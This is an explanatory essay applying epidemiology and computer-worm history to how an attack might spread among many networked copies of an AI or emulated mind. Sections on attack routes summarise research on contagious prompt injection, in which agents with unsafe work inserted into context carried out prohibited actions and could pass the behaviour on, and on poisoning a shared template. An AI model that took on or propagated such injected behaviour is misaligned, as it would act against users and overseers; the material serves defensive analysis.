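# How Fast Attacks Spread Among Networked Copies That No Distance Separates

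## What sets the speed of an outbreak

Infectious diseases and computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread by the same basic mechanism. Each infected host can infect others, so cases multiply until few uninfected hosts remain. A crop disease can take years to cross a continent, whereas some worms have reached most of the machines vulnerable to them within hours, and the Slammer worm of 2003 did so within minutes. Many diseases are slowed by distance, patchily distributed hosts and weak links between populations, but a worm on the open internet meets almost none of these obstacles.

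The same question arises for digital minds, meaning minds that run as software. If many copies of one such mind shared a network, would anything slow an attack that worked on all of them? Nobody has observed such an outbreak, so any answer has to rely on epidemiology, the history of computer worms and recent experiments with AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools and messages.

An attack that succeeds against one member of a uniform population will probably succeed against most of the rest, but how soon it reaches them depends on the pattern of contacts. Potato plants descended from a single ancestor through replanted tubers form one such population, which farmers may grow in fields across a continent. A spore has to travel between those fields on the wind or on boots, and it usually reaches neighbouring fields long before those a thousand kilometres away, so the disease tends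 to advance as a wave. A million copies of one digital mind on one network are also uniform, but a message between any two of them can take a fraction of a second.

The term "digital mind" covers both advanced AI systems and emulated brains (software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain). Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, use it only for computer systems capable of subjective experience. The 67 experts in their survey gave a median probability of 65% that such systems will exist by 2100, though the sample probably over-represents people who take the idea seriously. The broader definition is more useful for studying outbreaks because an attack spreads at the same speed whether or not its victims have experiences.

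A template is the stored file from which copies of a mind start. For an AI model, it is the file of weights, the numbers set during training. A copy is one running instance of a template. There are economic reasons to expect large populations of identical copies. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* says that one of the most basic features of software is that it can be reproduced exactly, quickly and easily if hardware is available. *Replication Ethics* (2017) adds that scanning one brain and copying the result N times would very plausibly take fewer resources than scanning N brains, and engineers would need to optimise the emulation only once.

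Population structure is any pattern of distance, grouping or links that makes some contacts more likely than others. A well-mixed population has no such structure, so each member is equally likely to contact any other. No human population is well mixed, since people meet their families far more often than they meet strangers. Models still usually start by assuming a well-mixed population, and this assumption seems more realistic for copies on a single open network than for people or potato plants.

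### Three routes of attack

An attack could reach the copies through a flaw in the machines or software that run them. The mind itself then hardly matters, because the attack takes over the computer underneath. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) describes worms as programs that exploit security flaws in widely used services, and predicts that worm writers will concentrate on services that are both uniform and common. A fleet of copies on identical servers would fit that description. Because this kind of attack depends on a shared platform, it can take over two quite different minds that run on the same vulnerable server software, but may not spread between two copies of one mind that run on different software.

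An attack can also travel as a message that changes a copy's behaviour and makes it pass the message on, without changing the template. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) places the infection in the agent's context, the running record of text and tool results it works from. One session of a model can therefore be infected while another session of the same model is clean, and a reset can clear the infection without giving any immunity. *Agent Smith* (2024) models such a population, in which agents that handle both images and text chat in random pairs. In each round, an infected questioner has a fixed chance of infecting the agent that answers.

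An attacker can also corrupt a source that all copies use, such as the template, a shared memory or a server that distributes updates. Each copy then becomes corrupted when it next reads from the source, without another copy having to infect it. If copies reload from the source at random moments, at an average rate f, the share still clean after time t is e^(−ft). It therefore takes ln10/f, or about 2.3 average reloading intervals, to corrupt 90% of them, whether there are a thousand copies or a billion. If they all reload every night, the next night's reload corrupts them all. The usual epidemic models don't apply here because they describe infection that passes from host to host, as worms and contagious messages do.

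### Contact, success, delay and recovery

How fast an infection spreads between hosts depends on four quantities. The first is the contact rate, the number of other hosts that an infected host contacts per unit of time. A worm's contact rate is how fast an infected machine tries network addresses, and a copy's is how often it sends something that another copy reads.

The next factor is the chance that a contact causes an infection, which depends partly on the share of contacts that are vulnerable hosts, meaning hosts the attack would infect if it reached them. The contact rate multiplied by this chance is β, the number of new infections one infected host causes per unit of time while nearly all other hosts are still uninfected. If an infected host tries 1,000 addresses an hour and one address in 500 belongs to a host it can infect, β is 2 per hour.

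Wu and colleagues measured something close to the chance of infection for AI agents. Across four model configurations, agents carried out a prohibited action in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of tasks when the researchers added a record of unsafe work already under way to the agents' context. The experiment did not test whether the agents would pass the behaviour on. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) splits the chance of infection into the chances that the attack is delivered, that it works on arrival, and that it persists. If each is 50%, one contact in eight produces a lasting infection.

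The speed of an outbreak also depends on the generation interval, which is epidemiologists' term for the time between one host's infection and the infections it causes. For software this interval can be very short, but it isn't always. The personal assistants simulated in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) cannot contact each other directly and can infect one another only through the files that their users exchange. The attack spreads only when an infected assistant's user asks for a new document and somebody else's assistant later reads it, so its pace depends on people's working habits, however fast the model runs.

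The recovery rate, γ, is the rate at which infected hosts stop being infectious, whether through immunity, repair, a reset or quarantine. While cases are few, their number grows at the rate β − γ. With β at 2 per hour and no recovery, cases double about every 21 minutes. If γ is 1 per hour, doubling takes about 42 minutes. If γ exceeds β, the outbreak shrinks.

These quantities also give the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of hosts that one infected host infects when all others are susceptible. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, explain that estimates usually combine the contact rate, the likelihood of infection per contact and the duration of contagiousness. In the simplest models, R0 equals β/γ. An outbreak can grow if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. For a uniform population of agents, Wu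 and colleagues write the equivalent as R0 = dq, where d is the expected number of handoffs a session makes while infected and q is the chance that a recipient adopts the behaviour. If an infected session hands work to four others before someone resets it, and 30% of them adopt the behaviour, R0 is 1.2. Wu and colleagues did not estimate R0 from their own data and state that they did not demonstrate a self-sustaining cascade.

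R0 depends on how hosts come into contact as well as on the germ. Delamater and colleagues cite a review with feasible values for measles from 3.7 to 203.3, because contact patterns differ so much between places and periods. R0 counts the new cases that each case causes, whether they follow within a day or after several months, so it doesn't measure speed. *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention* (Dushoff and Park, 2021) calls R the strength of an epidemic and its growth rate r the speed, and the generation interval links the two. If every host infects others exactly T after catching the infection, cases multiply by R0 in each interval T, so R0 = e^(rT).

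One of their illustrations is an Ebola-like disease with an R of 1.5 and a mean generation interval of 16.2 days. It grows at about 0.027 per day, so cases double roughly every 26 days. If every interval shrank from days to seconds and R stayed the same, cases would double roughly every 26 seconds. An attack on digital minds could therefore spread very fast without being unusually contagious.

### The logistic model

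The simplest model of a whole outbreak keeps β and drops both delay and recovery. Let i be the infected share of the vulnerable hosts. Each infected host makes β successful contacts per unit of time, but only a fraction 1 − i of them land on hosts not yet infected. So

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

This is the logistic equation. Early on, 1 − i is close to 1 and the infected share grows as e^(βt), which gives a doubling time of ln2/β. Growth slows later because more and more contacts hit hosts that already have the infection. (A host that never recovers keeps infecting for as long as there are targets, so R0 has no finite value in this model, although the doubling time is perfectly definite.)

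The time to any given level follows from a convenient property of the equation: the ratio of infected to uninfected hosts, i/(1 − i), grows as e^(βt) through the whole outbreak. With one case among N hosts the ratio starts at 1/(N − 1). At 90% infected it is 9. It must therefore grow by a factor of 9(N − 1), which takes

t = [ln(N − 1) + ln9]/β

For N = 1,000,000 the bracket is 13.8 + 2.2 = 16.0, and dividing by ln 2 gives about 23 doublings. The infection reaches 90% of a million hosts in about 23 days if it doubles once a day, or about 23 minutes if it doubles once a minute.

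Population size has little effect on how long an outbreak takes to reach 90% of hosts. A thousand hosts take about 13 doublings, a million take about 23, and a billion take about 33. Going from a million hosts to a billion therefore delays the 90% mark by about 43%, while halving β delays it by 100%. Monitoring is difficult because infections stay rare for much of the outbreak. After ten of the 23 doublings, only about 0.1% of the million hosts are infected. An alarm set at 1% leaves just under ten doublings until 90%, which is ample time to respond if a doubling takes a day but hardly any if it takes a minute.

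Staniford and colleagues derived this equation for Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, and fitted it to the rate of probes arriving at one site. They found a β (their K) of about 1.8 per hour, which gives a doubling time of roughly 23 minutes. The curve was a reasonable first approximation, and the worm was close to saturation when it switched itself off at midnight. When it started spreading again on 1 August, β was about 0.7 per hour, a doubling time of roughly an hour. The code was the same, so they inferred that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to a little under 40% of what it had been in July, because owners had fixed the rest.

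That second outbreak shows a limit to the claim that time grows only with the logarithm of N, which holds if β stays constant. A worm that guesses addresses at random, like Code Red, finds targets more often when there are more of them, so a larger vulnerable population raises β and can be infected sooner than a small one. Copies that already hold each other's addresses would not need to guess, so their β would depend on how often they send messages and how often those messages infect the recipient.

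### Equal contact, equal susceptibility, no response

The 23-minute figure depends on several assumptions, probably most of all on equal contact. Software does not always spread under that condition. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, followed infections among several hundred thousand office PCs when viruses travelled largely on diskettes. Even the successful viruses took months or years to become widespread. The paper attributes this to people mostly swapping disks and programs locally, which in its models can make growth very slow, even roughly linear. The first version of Code Red also grew linearly, but because of a bug. Its copies on all the infected machines tried the same fixed sequences of addresses, so new victims repeated old attempts, and the worm never compromised many machines.

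The assumption that all hosts are equally susceptible seems safer for copies of one template than for almost any natural population, at least when the attack exploits a flaw in shared software. It is less safe when the attack spreads through messages, because copies with identical weights may hold different instructions and histories, and the infection that Wu and colleagues describe acts through these. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that real fleets of agents depart from the simple theory through shared backends, correlated credentials, finite size, adaptive defenders and connections that change over time. Some of these departures could speed up an attack, since a shared backend or a reused credential could give an attacker access to many hosts at once.

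The model also leaves out any response by defenders. Dushoff and Park show that isolating infected individuals at a constant rate stops an epidemic only if that rate is at least the epidemic's growth rate r. Defenders therefore have to find and isolate each infected host within about 35 hours on average if cases double daily, and within about 87 seconds if cases double every minute.

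## How distance slows a disease

In the logistic model any host can infect any other, but most diseases don't spread like that. An infected potato plant mainly infects the plants around it, and once those have the disease, most of its spores land on already infected leaves. Deep inside the infected area almost no healthy plants remain, so nearly all new cases appear in a band along the edge.

The length of the outbreak's edge, rather than its total number of cases, therefore determines how fast it grows. If the edge advances 2 km a day in every direction, an infected area with a radius of 100 km doubles in about 21 days, but one with a radius of 1,000 km takes about 207 days. In a well-mixed population, the doubling time stays the same until uninfected hosts become scarce.

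### The speed of the front

The standard model of a moving front adds movement to the logistic equation. If i is the infected share of hosts at a given place, then

∂i/∂t = ri(1 − i) + D∇²i

The first term is logistic growth, where r is the early growth rate of cases. The second term is diffusion, which carries infection from places with more of it to places with less. The diffusion coefficient D measures how quickly the infection moves at random. On a flat surface, the mean squared distance from the starting point grows as 4Dt. If D is 10 km² per day, the infection is typically about 6 km from its origin after one day and only about 63 km away after 100 days, because many of the random steps cancel out.

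Hallatschek and Fisher (2014), in *The acceleration of evolutionary spread by long-range dispersal*, credit the constant-speed front to two works of 1937, one by Ronald Fisher and one by Andrey Kolmogorov and colleagues. The equation now carries the name Fisher–KPP, after Fisher, Kolmogorov, Petrovsky and Piskunov. It originally described a beneficial mutation spreading through a population, but the same mathematics applies to a disease. The front moves at

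c = 2√(rD)

The formula comes from the leading edge, where cases are so rare that 1 − i is almost 1. Suppose the infected share falls off with distance x as e^(−λ(x − ct)), where a larger λ means a steeper front. Putting this into the equation gives cλ = r + Dλ², or c = r/λ + Dλ. A very shallow front could move faster, but only if the infection had already spread thinly over a long distance. An outbreak that starts in one place settles at the lowest possible speed, which occurs when λ = √(r/D) and equals 2√(rD).

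With r = 0.1 per day and D = 10 km² per day, the front moves 2 km a day and takes 1,000 days to cross a region 2,000 km wide. Diffusion without growth would typically carry the infection only about 200 km in that time. At the same r, the infection reaches 90% of a well-mixed population of a million in about 160 days.

A larger region also delays a wave much more than it delays a well-mixed outbreak. A region with four times the area is twice as wide, so the front takes 2,000 days to cross it. If the number of hosts also quadruples, the well-mixed outbreak takes only two more doublings, which add about 14 days.

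Because c depends on the square root of r, faster growth speeds up a wave less than it speeds up a well-mixed outbreak. If r were 100 times higher, the front would move ten times faster and cross the original region in 100 days, while the well-mixed outbreak would be 100 times faster and reach 90% in about 1.6 days. Local contact would therefore slow an attack with a very short generation interval even more, in relative terms, than it slows a crop disease.

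The front of a plant disease also moves back between growing seasons. *Pandemics of Focal Plant Disease, a Model* (van den Bosch, Metz and Zadoks, 1999) gives this distance as (1/λ)ln(1/ε), where ε is the share of infected spots that survive until the next crop. In the example above, λ is 0.1 per km, so if only one spot in 1,000 survives the winter, the front moves back 69 km. It advances 240 km in a growing season of 120 days, so the net advance is 171 km a year. This is the same order of magnitude as the speeds the paper cites for tobacco blue mould, a fungus-like disease. It spread about 50 km a year in North America between 1931 and 1950, and about 130 km a year in Europe and the Mediterranean after it appeared in England in 1959.

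The Black Death is the best-known human example of such a wave. Thomas (2013), in *Disease moves like ripples on a pond*, reports a speed of about 6 km a day, roughly the distance a person might have walked from one town to the next. The figure has no margin of error and is probably best read as an order of magnitude. Older models often used 200 to 400 miles a year, or only about 1 to 2 km a day. Any single speed also averages over journeys by land and by ship, and depends on dates that chroniclers recorded unevenly.

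### Distance measured by traffic

Air travel has made geographic distance a poor guide to when a disease will arrive. The 2009 H1N1 influenza, first reported in Mexico, reached both Europe and Asia within two weeks, according to *Epidemic Arrival Times; Theory, Discussion, and Limitations* (2020). *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena* (Brockmann and Helbing, 2013) found that, across 140 countries, distance from Mexico accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the date of the first confirmed case.

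Brockmann and Helbing replaced kilometres with a measure based on where travellers go. If P is the fraction of travellers leaving place n who go to place m, the effective distance from n to m is

d = 1 − log P

The busier a route is, therefore, the shorter its effective length. With natural logarithms, a route that carries half of a city's departing travellers has an effective length of about 1.7, while one that carries 1% has a length of about 5.6. The definition uses a logarithm because the probabilities along a journey multiply, while distances add. If two places have no direct link, or only a weak one, the effective distance between them is the length of the shortest route through other places. Two legs that each carry half of the travellers add up to 3.4, which is shorter than a direct route that carries 1%.

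Effective distance usually differs between the two directions of a route. A small airport might send 90% of its passengers to a hub, which sends only 0.1% of its own passengers back. The distance is 1.1 towards the hub and 7.9 away from it. A disease is therefore more likely to spread early from a remote place to a hub than from the hub to that place.

To test the measure, Brockmann and Helbing simulated a pandemic that began in Hong Kong and spread between populations linked by 4,069 airports and 25,453 direct connections. Geographic distance accounted for 34% of the variation in arrival times and effective distance for 97%. On a map drawn by effective distance, the scattered outbreak appeared as a regular wave moving outwards at constant speed. This agreement is less impressive because the simulated disease travelled along the same traffic network that defined the effective distances.

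In the real epidemics of H1N1 and SARS, which spread to 29 countries in the 2003 data, arrival times rose roughly in a straight line with effective distance, though with more scatter than in the simulation. Brockmann and Helbing fitted both epidemics afterwards, using recorded arrival dates. They also tested each country as the possible source by checking how well effective distance from it matched those dates. The best matches were Mexico for H1N1 and China for SARS, the known sources.

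The method is useful because it can compare cities' arrival times before anyone knows how contagious a disease is. Arrival time is effective distance divided by an effective speed. The speed depends on properties of the disease, such as R0, and on how much people travel overall, but it is the same for every destination. A city at effective distance 12 should therefore take about twice as long to see its first cases as a city at distance 6. Predicting the actual dates is harder. *Effective Distances for Epidemics Spreading on Complex Networks* (2016) reports that methods based on the single shortest route significantly overestimate arrival times, and that counting all possible routes gives better estimates.

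The relevant traffic is whatever carries the infection. Brockmann and Helbing used a model of food shipments between 412 districts to trace the source of the 2011 outbreak of a dangerous *E. coli* strain in Germany, which caused about 4,000 cases and 53 deaths. For most of the period they examined, their method pointed to the district of Uelzen, where investigators had traced the contaminated sprouts to a farm. Several other districts scored almost as well, so the method narrowed the search but did not conclusively identify the source.

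### Waves that accelerate

Effective distance keeps the idea of a constant speed by changing how distance is measured. Over ordinary geographic distance, some diseases speed up as they spread, even without aircraft, because wind or birds carry them far ahead of the front.

Van den Bosch and colleagues show that a front keeps a constant speed only if the chance of infection falls exponentially or faster with distance at long range. If it falls more slowly, a few spores land far ahead and start new outbreaks, which grow and send out spores of their own. Skelsey, With and Garrett (2013), in *Pest and Disease Management*, describe the result as expansion in "leaps and bounds" ahead of the main wave.

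Mundt, Sackett and colleagues (2009), in *Long-Distance Dispersal and Accelerating Waves of Disease*, looked for this pattern in a plant disease in experimental plots less than 100 m across, historical crop epidemics that crossed continents, West Nile virus in North America, and H5N1 bird flu in Eurasia and Africa. In every case, the distance the front had covered grew exponentially, and its speed rose in proportion to that distance. According to a summary from Oregon State University, where several of the researchers worked, this work helps explain diseases such as potato blight, but diseases spread by contact or close proximity mostly keep a fairly constant speed.

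A simple version of the model assumes that the chance of infection falls as distance to the power −b. The speed of the front is then

v = rs/b

where s is the distance the front has already covered. Mundt and colleagues estimated that b would have to lie between 1.74 and 2.36 to produce the spread seen in the field. If b is 2 and r is again 0.1 per day, the front moves 5 km a day when it is 100 km from its origin and 50 km a day when it is 1,000 km away. Starting from 10 km out, it reaches 2,000 km in about 106 days. The constant front of the earlier example would need 995 days.

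Later fieldwork supports the acceleration but not a universal value of b. In *Focus expansion and stability of the spread parameter estimate* (2017), Ojiambo, Gent and colleagues followed downy mildew, a disease of cucumbers and related crops, through the eastern United States in seven successive years. The front sped up as it advanced, but estimates of b ranged from 1.51 to 4.16. At r = 0.1 per day, the distance covered would double about every 10 days at the lowest value and every 29 days at the highest. A forecast that used an earlier year's b could therefore be badly wrong.

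Exponential acceleration also has a theoretical problem. Smooth equations immediately put a tiny fraction of an infection at every distance, and those fractions then grow. Real infections arrive as whole spores or travellers, and none may reach a distant place for a long time. When Hallatschek and Fisher modelled individual jumps, the infection spread faster than a steady wave but slower than exponentially. Suppose that, on a flat surface, the chance of a jump to a particular point falls as distance to the power −(2 + μ). If μ is above 3, the front keeps a constant speed. If μ is 2.5, the radius eventually grows with the square of time, so an outbreak twice as old reaches four times as far. If μ is below 2, the radius grows faster than any fixed power of time, though still not exponentially. Field records probably cover too short a period to distinguish such steep growth from a true exponential.

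Long-distance jumps can matter even when they are rare. In *Risk of exotic disease introduction and propagation in the Austrian swine trade*, simulated outbreaks spread locally for an average of 143 days before the first long-distance jump. The disease reached only a small fraction of municipalities directly through such jumps, but the clusters that grew from them made up about 20% of all affected regions. Some pests spread mainly through long jumps. *Role of Human-Mediated Dispersal in the Spread of the Pinewood Nematode* attributes only 8.8% of this tree-killing worm's dispersal in China to local spread, defined as within 7.5 km.

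### Potato blight and southern corn leaf blight

The potato blight of the 1840s spread locally, on the wind and through transport by people. In *Reconstructing historic and modern potato late blight outbreaks using text analytics*, Saffer, Tateosian and colleagues (2024) used a computer to search US patent office reports from the time, which included agricultural news, and mapped where growers had reported the disease.

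| Year | New places reported | States and provinces reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 5 | New York, Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware, Connecticut |
| 1844 | 107 | Ohio, Massachusetts, Rhode Island, Vermont, New Hampshire, Maine, Nova Scotia |
| 1845 | 53 | Michigan, Illinois, Indiana, Maryland, New Brunswick |

The disease spread roughly 1,100 km west from New York to Illinois in two years, an average of about 1.5 km a day, including winters. That resembles a slow front, but the records are too rough to show whether it accelerated, because they show only where people noticed and reported the disease, and growers paid more attention to it after 1843. One letter from 1844 claimed that farmers in Nova Scotia, who shipped potatoes to Boston, had known the rot for a long time. Several reports mention disease near rivers that traders used to carry seed potatoes inland, so boats may have carried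 the disease along some routes where a map would suggest the wind did.

The disease crossed the Atlantic by ship. The ocean should otherwise have been a formidable barrier, since spores would have had to travel thousands of kilometres without a potato field. Reader's *The Fungus That Conquered Europe, Led to the Irish Migration* traces the European epidemic to seed potatoes that Belgian farmers ordered from America to improve their yields. According to *The Continental Famine*, the infection was already spreading from Belgium in 1844.

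The disease moved much faster the following year. By mid-July 1845 it was throughout Belgium and had entered the Netherlands, and the Irish press first noted it on 6 September, according to Ó'Gráda (2012) in *The Great Hunger 1845–1850*. Ireland is roughly 800 km from Belgium, which suggests a speed of about 15 km a day. This estimate is based on the dates of reports, and the disease may have been in Ireland before anyone wrote about it. It is also unknown whether airborne spores or diseased potatoes brought blight from the mainland, according to Clemson University's *The Biogeography of the Irish Potato Famine*.

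The southern corn leaf blight of 1970 crossed a comparable distance in a more uniform crop. Around 85% of the maize in the United States that year carried Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, an inherited trait that spared seed companies from removing tassels by hand. It also made the plants highly susceptible to a new strain of leaf fungus. The disease spread from Florida to the northern Corn Belt, roughly 2,000 km away, within one growing season and destroyed about 15% of the national crop. A front moving 2 km a day would have needed almost three years. Even though most maize fields were vulnerable, the wind-borne spores still took months to cross the country, and seed companies could begin switching back to resistant maize for later seasons.

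### When no host is near or far

Distance slows a disease only while contacts stay local. The more often an infection jumps past the nearest hosts, the less its arrival time depends on distance. *Decelerating Spread of West Nile Virus by Percolation* includes the extreme case, in which hosts disperse only to sites chosen at random from the whole landscape. The population is then well mixed, so the disease has no front and its wave speed is undefined.

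Effective distance leads to the same result for software. In Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's announcement of the 2013 paper, Helbing said he expected the theory to help explain the spread of computer viruses too. If 1,000 groups of digital minds each divided their messages equally among the other 999, the effective distance between every pair would be 1 + ln 999, or about 7.9. Wherever an attack began, every other group would be equally far from it, and no group could expect the attack to reach it later because of where its servers were.

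## How patchy populations end outbreaks and keep different types alive

A moving front needs hosts along its whole path, but many hosts live in patches such as towns, islands or meadows, with little to infect in between. If an infection uses up the hosts in one patch before it reaches another, it dies out. Gaps between hosts can therefore stop an outbreak, whereas distance alone only delays it.

Ecologists call a set of local populations linked by occasional movement a metapopulation, and each local population a patch. *Epidemic modeling in metapopulation systems with heterogeneous coupling pattern* (Colizza and Vespignani, 2007) describes the classic theory as dealing with species that keep dying out in some places and recolonising them from others. A disease can likewise disappear from every town it enters and still persist in the country, provided it keeps reaching new towns before it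 dies out in the old ones.

### How an outbreak burns out

Measles is the best-studied example because it gives lifelong immunity and has no host other than people. Each epidemic uses up the people who can still catch the disease. *Measles on the Edge*, which draws on records from England and Wales between 1944 and 1964, explains that the next epidemic can start only after births have replaced them. In the trough between epidemics, a town may have only a handful of cases. If by chance none of them leads to another, the virus disappears from the town until a visitor brings it back.

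The statistician Maurice Bartlett estimated in 1957 and 1960 how large a town must be for measles to survive these troughs. *Measles Endemicity in Insular Populations* (Black, 1966) summarises his argument. About 30 cases a year would keep the disease going if they followed one another at even intervals, but because they come in waves, Bartlett calculated that a city needs about 2,500 a year. The figure from British and American city records was higher still, as measles faded out wherever there were fewer than 4,000 to 5,000 reported cases a year. He therefore suggested that it would fade out in any city with fewer than 250,000 to 300,000 inhabitants. Epidemiologists call this population threshold the critical community size. *Dynamics of Measles Epidemics* (Bjørnstad, Finkenstädt and Grenfell) later put it at 300,000 to 500,000 for large British cities.

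These are surprisingly big numbers for such a contagious disease. A model by Nåsell (1999), in *On the time to extinction in recurrent epidemics*, helps to explain them. The average number of people infected at any moment is

N(R0 − 1)/(αR0)

and the typical random deviation from that average is roughly

√[N(R0 − 1)]/R0

where N is the population and α is the average lifetime divided by the duration of an infection. Nåsell quotes values for measles of 15 for R0, 70 years for a lifetime and 12 days for an infection, which make α about 2,130. A city of a million then has about 438 infected people on average, give or take 249. A city of 300,000 has about 131, give or take 137, so a spell with no cases at all is well within the normal range. The average shrinks in proportion to the population, but the random deviation shrinks only with its square root.

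The close match with Bartlett's threshold is probably partly luck, because the formulas become unreliable when the deviation is as large as the average, and they ignore school terms and other seasonal effects. Nåsell also found that Bartlett's own formula greatly underestimates the time to extinction under some conditions. City records are therefore stronger evidence for the threshold than the mathematics is. *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles* (Conlan and Grenfell, 2007) shows that the threshold also shifts with the birth rate, which determines how quickly a town regains susceptible people, so it isn't a fixed property of the virus.

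Cities are an imperfect test because travellers keep bringing measles back, which can hide the times it died out. Black therefore looked at 19 island communities between 1949 and 1964. The table gives some of his results.

| Island or group | Population | New susceptible people per year | Share of months with measles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 550,000 | 16,700 | 100% |
| Fiji | 346,000 | 13,400 | 64% |
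| Iceland | 160,000 | 4,490 | 61% |
| Samoa | 118,000 | 4,440 | 28% |
| Guam | 63,000 | 2,200 | 80% |
| Tonga | 57,000 | 2,040 | 12% |
| Cook Islands | 16,000 | 678 | 6% |

Measles died out at some point on every island except Hawaii, and it may have died out there too, with travellers reintroducing it before anyone noticed a gap. Guam had measles far more often than expected for its size, which Black attributes to its transient military population and frequent flights. *Persistence in Epidemic Metapopulations* similarly found that measles and whooping cough died out less often in countries where migrants made up more of the population.

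Within islands, by contrast, separation went with longer epidemics. Among seven communities with similar numbers of new susceptible people, epidemics lasted longer where people lived further apart. Black estimated that an epidemic in a very crowded community of this size would end in about four months. Slower spread makes the supply of susceptible people last longer, so measles might persist in a dispersed community somewhat below the usual population threshold, though probably not below 200,000.

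An outbreak also burns out only if the infection leaves its hosts. The chickenpox virus can lie dormant in a person for decades and then become infectious again, and Black puts its critical community size at less than 1,000. Measles never reactivates like this. Wild monkeys are fully susceptible to it but catch it only where they live close to people, apparently because their separate troops are too small to sustain it.

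### From one patch to the next

An R0 above 1 means an infection can grow within a patch. Whether it spreads across the metapopulation depends on the between-group reproduction number, R*, the average number of new patches that one infected patch infects. Colizza and Vespignani (2008) derived a formula for this number in *Invasion threshold in heterogeneous metapopulation networks*.

Suppose that every patch contains N hosts and has links to k other patches. An outbreak infects a share a of the hosts in a patch, and each of them stays infectious for an average time of 1/γ, where γ is the recovery rate. Hosts leave the patch at a rate p and divide evenly among its links. During the outbreak, the average number of infectious hosts that arrive in each neighbouring patch is therefore

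λ = paN/(γk)

An arrival doesn't always start an outbreak, because it may recover before it infects anyone. In the standard model, a single case leads to nothing with probability 1/R0, so λ cases all fail with probability (1/R0)^λ. One neighbour passed the infection to this patch in the first place, which leaves k − 1 that it could still infect. Hence

R* = (k − 1)[1 − (1/R0)^λ]

If R* is below 1, each infected patch infects fewer than one other on average, and the chain of outbreaks ends. Colizza and Vespignani call R* = 1 the global invasion threshold. R* must exceed 1 for an infection to reach a substantial share of the patches.

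If each patch has 1,000 hosts and ten links, an infection with an R0 of 1.2 that lasts five days infects about 310 hosts in a full local outbreak. If one host in a thousand leaves each day, only about 1.6 infectious hosts leave during the outbreak, and most of them start no new outbreak. R* is about 0.25, so an infection that starts in one patch reaches only about 1.3 patches, including the first, before it disappears. Almost the whole metapopulation would escape, even though every patch the infection reached could have a serious outbreak.

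For R* to exceed 1 in this example, about four hosts must leave each patch per day. The threshold depends on the number of travellers rather than the share of the population that travels, so a patch of 10,000 would also need about four departures a day, or one host in 2,500.

The protection weakens quickly as R0 rises, because more hosts catch the infection and each arrival is more likely to start an outbreak. At an R0 of 2, it takes about three departures a week to cross the threshold, but at an R0 of 10, one every ten days is enough. Patches with few links between them can stop a weakly contagious infection, but stopping a highly contagious one requires almost complete separation.

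Uneven links also lower the threshold. In simulations with up to 100,000 patches, Colizza and Vespignani found that an infection could invade at lower rates of movement if a few patches had very many links, even with the same average number of links. Using realistic numbers for modern transport, they concluded that cutting travel by a factor of ten would not bring a typical epidemic below the threshold. They present this as a rough calculation, since real traffic is more complicated than their model, but other studies also found travel restrictions ineffective against global epidemics.

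R* depends on the relative speeds of infection, recovery and movement, so it would stay the same if all three became a thousand times faster. Software could therefore benefit from the threshold in principle, despite its short generation intervals. The model's assumption that hosts recover and then become immune is a more serious difficulty. In the simplest worm model, infected machines never recover, so 1/γ has no limit and any working link will eventually carry the infection across. Resetting an infected AI agent without making it immune, as Wu and colleagues describe, would not ensure burnout either, because the infection could circulate within a patch indefinitely and have repeated chances to leave.

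### Separation keeps different types alive

When patches lose a species or a disease at different times, those that still have it can spread it back to the others. This can preserve types that would disappear from a well-mixed population. Carl Huffaker demonstrated this in *Experimental Studies on Predation* (1958) with two species of mite, one that feeds on oranges and another that eats the first. In his simpler arrangements of oranges and rubber balls, the predators found and ate nearly all the prey and then starved.

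He then built a larger system with 252 oranges and covered most of each orange's surface to spread the food thinly over many places. Petroleum jelly barriers obstructed the mites' paths between oranges. Small wooden posts let the prey drift across the barriers on silk threads, which the predators could not do. The prey kept reaching empty oranges before the predators, and both populations went through three cycles of growth and decline before the system collapsed.

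A predator that eats everything on one orange is in much the same position as a pathogen that has infected every host in one patch. Only this arrangement sustained repeated cycles, so the experiment shows that separation can allow coexistence, but not how often it does. The result also depended on which species could cross the gaps. If the predators had drifted as easily as the prey, they would presumably have arrived soon after the prey and eaten them as before.

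Kerr, Riley and colleagues (2002), in *Local Dispersal Promotes Biodiversity in a Real-Life Game of Rock–Paper–Scissors*, tested how local contact affects competition among three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, each of which could beat only one of the others. One strain produced a toxin, a second was sensitive to it, and a third was resistant. The toxin producer killed the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one because resistance slows growth, and the resistant strain outgrew the toxin producer because making the toxin slows growth even more.

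The researchers grew the strains together in three ways for about a week, moving them to fresh food every day. In a shaken flask, every cell could meet every other. In the other two setups, the bacteria grew on the solid surface of a plate. The daily transfer preserved the position of each clump on the static plates but mixed up the positions on the others.

All three strains survived on the static plate. In the flask and on the mixed plates, the toxin-producing strain wiped out the sensitive one, and the resistant strain then replaced the toxin producer. Since the mixed plates had the same solid surface as the static ones, the difference must have come from local contact. On the static plate, clumps of each strain spread into clumps of the strain they could beat and lost ground to the strain that beat them. The boundaries kept moving, but the sensitive bacteria always had some places with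 no toxin producer nearby.

Local contact could preserve all three strains only because each could beat one of the others. If one strain could have beaten both of the others, slower mixing would probably just have delayed its takeover. Separation also preserves only differences that already exist. A million identical copies of a digital mind, divided into a thousand groups, would stay identical unless later training, different instructions or some other change made the groups diverge.

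### Why local spread can favour less destructive pathogens

Separation can also change the pathogen. Virulence is the harm a pathogen does to its host. A pathogen that multiplies faster inside a host often infects others at a higher rate, but it may also kill the host sooner, leaving it less time to spread. Given this trade-off, evolution in a well-mixed population tends to favour the strain that infects the most hosts overall.

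If infection is local, a fast-killing strain also soon runs out of healthy hosts nearby, while a milder strain elsewhere still has healthy neighbours. The milder strain can therefore leave more descendants in the long run, even though it would lose in a well-mixed population.

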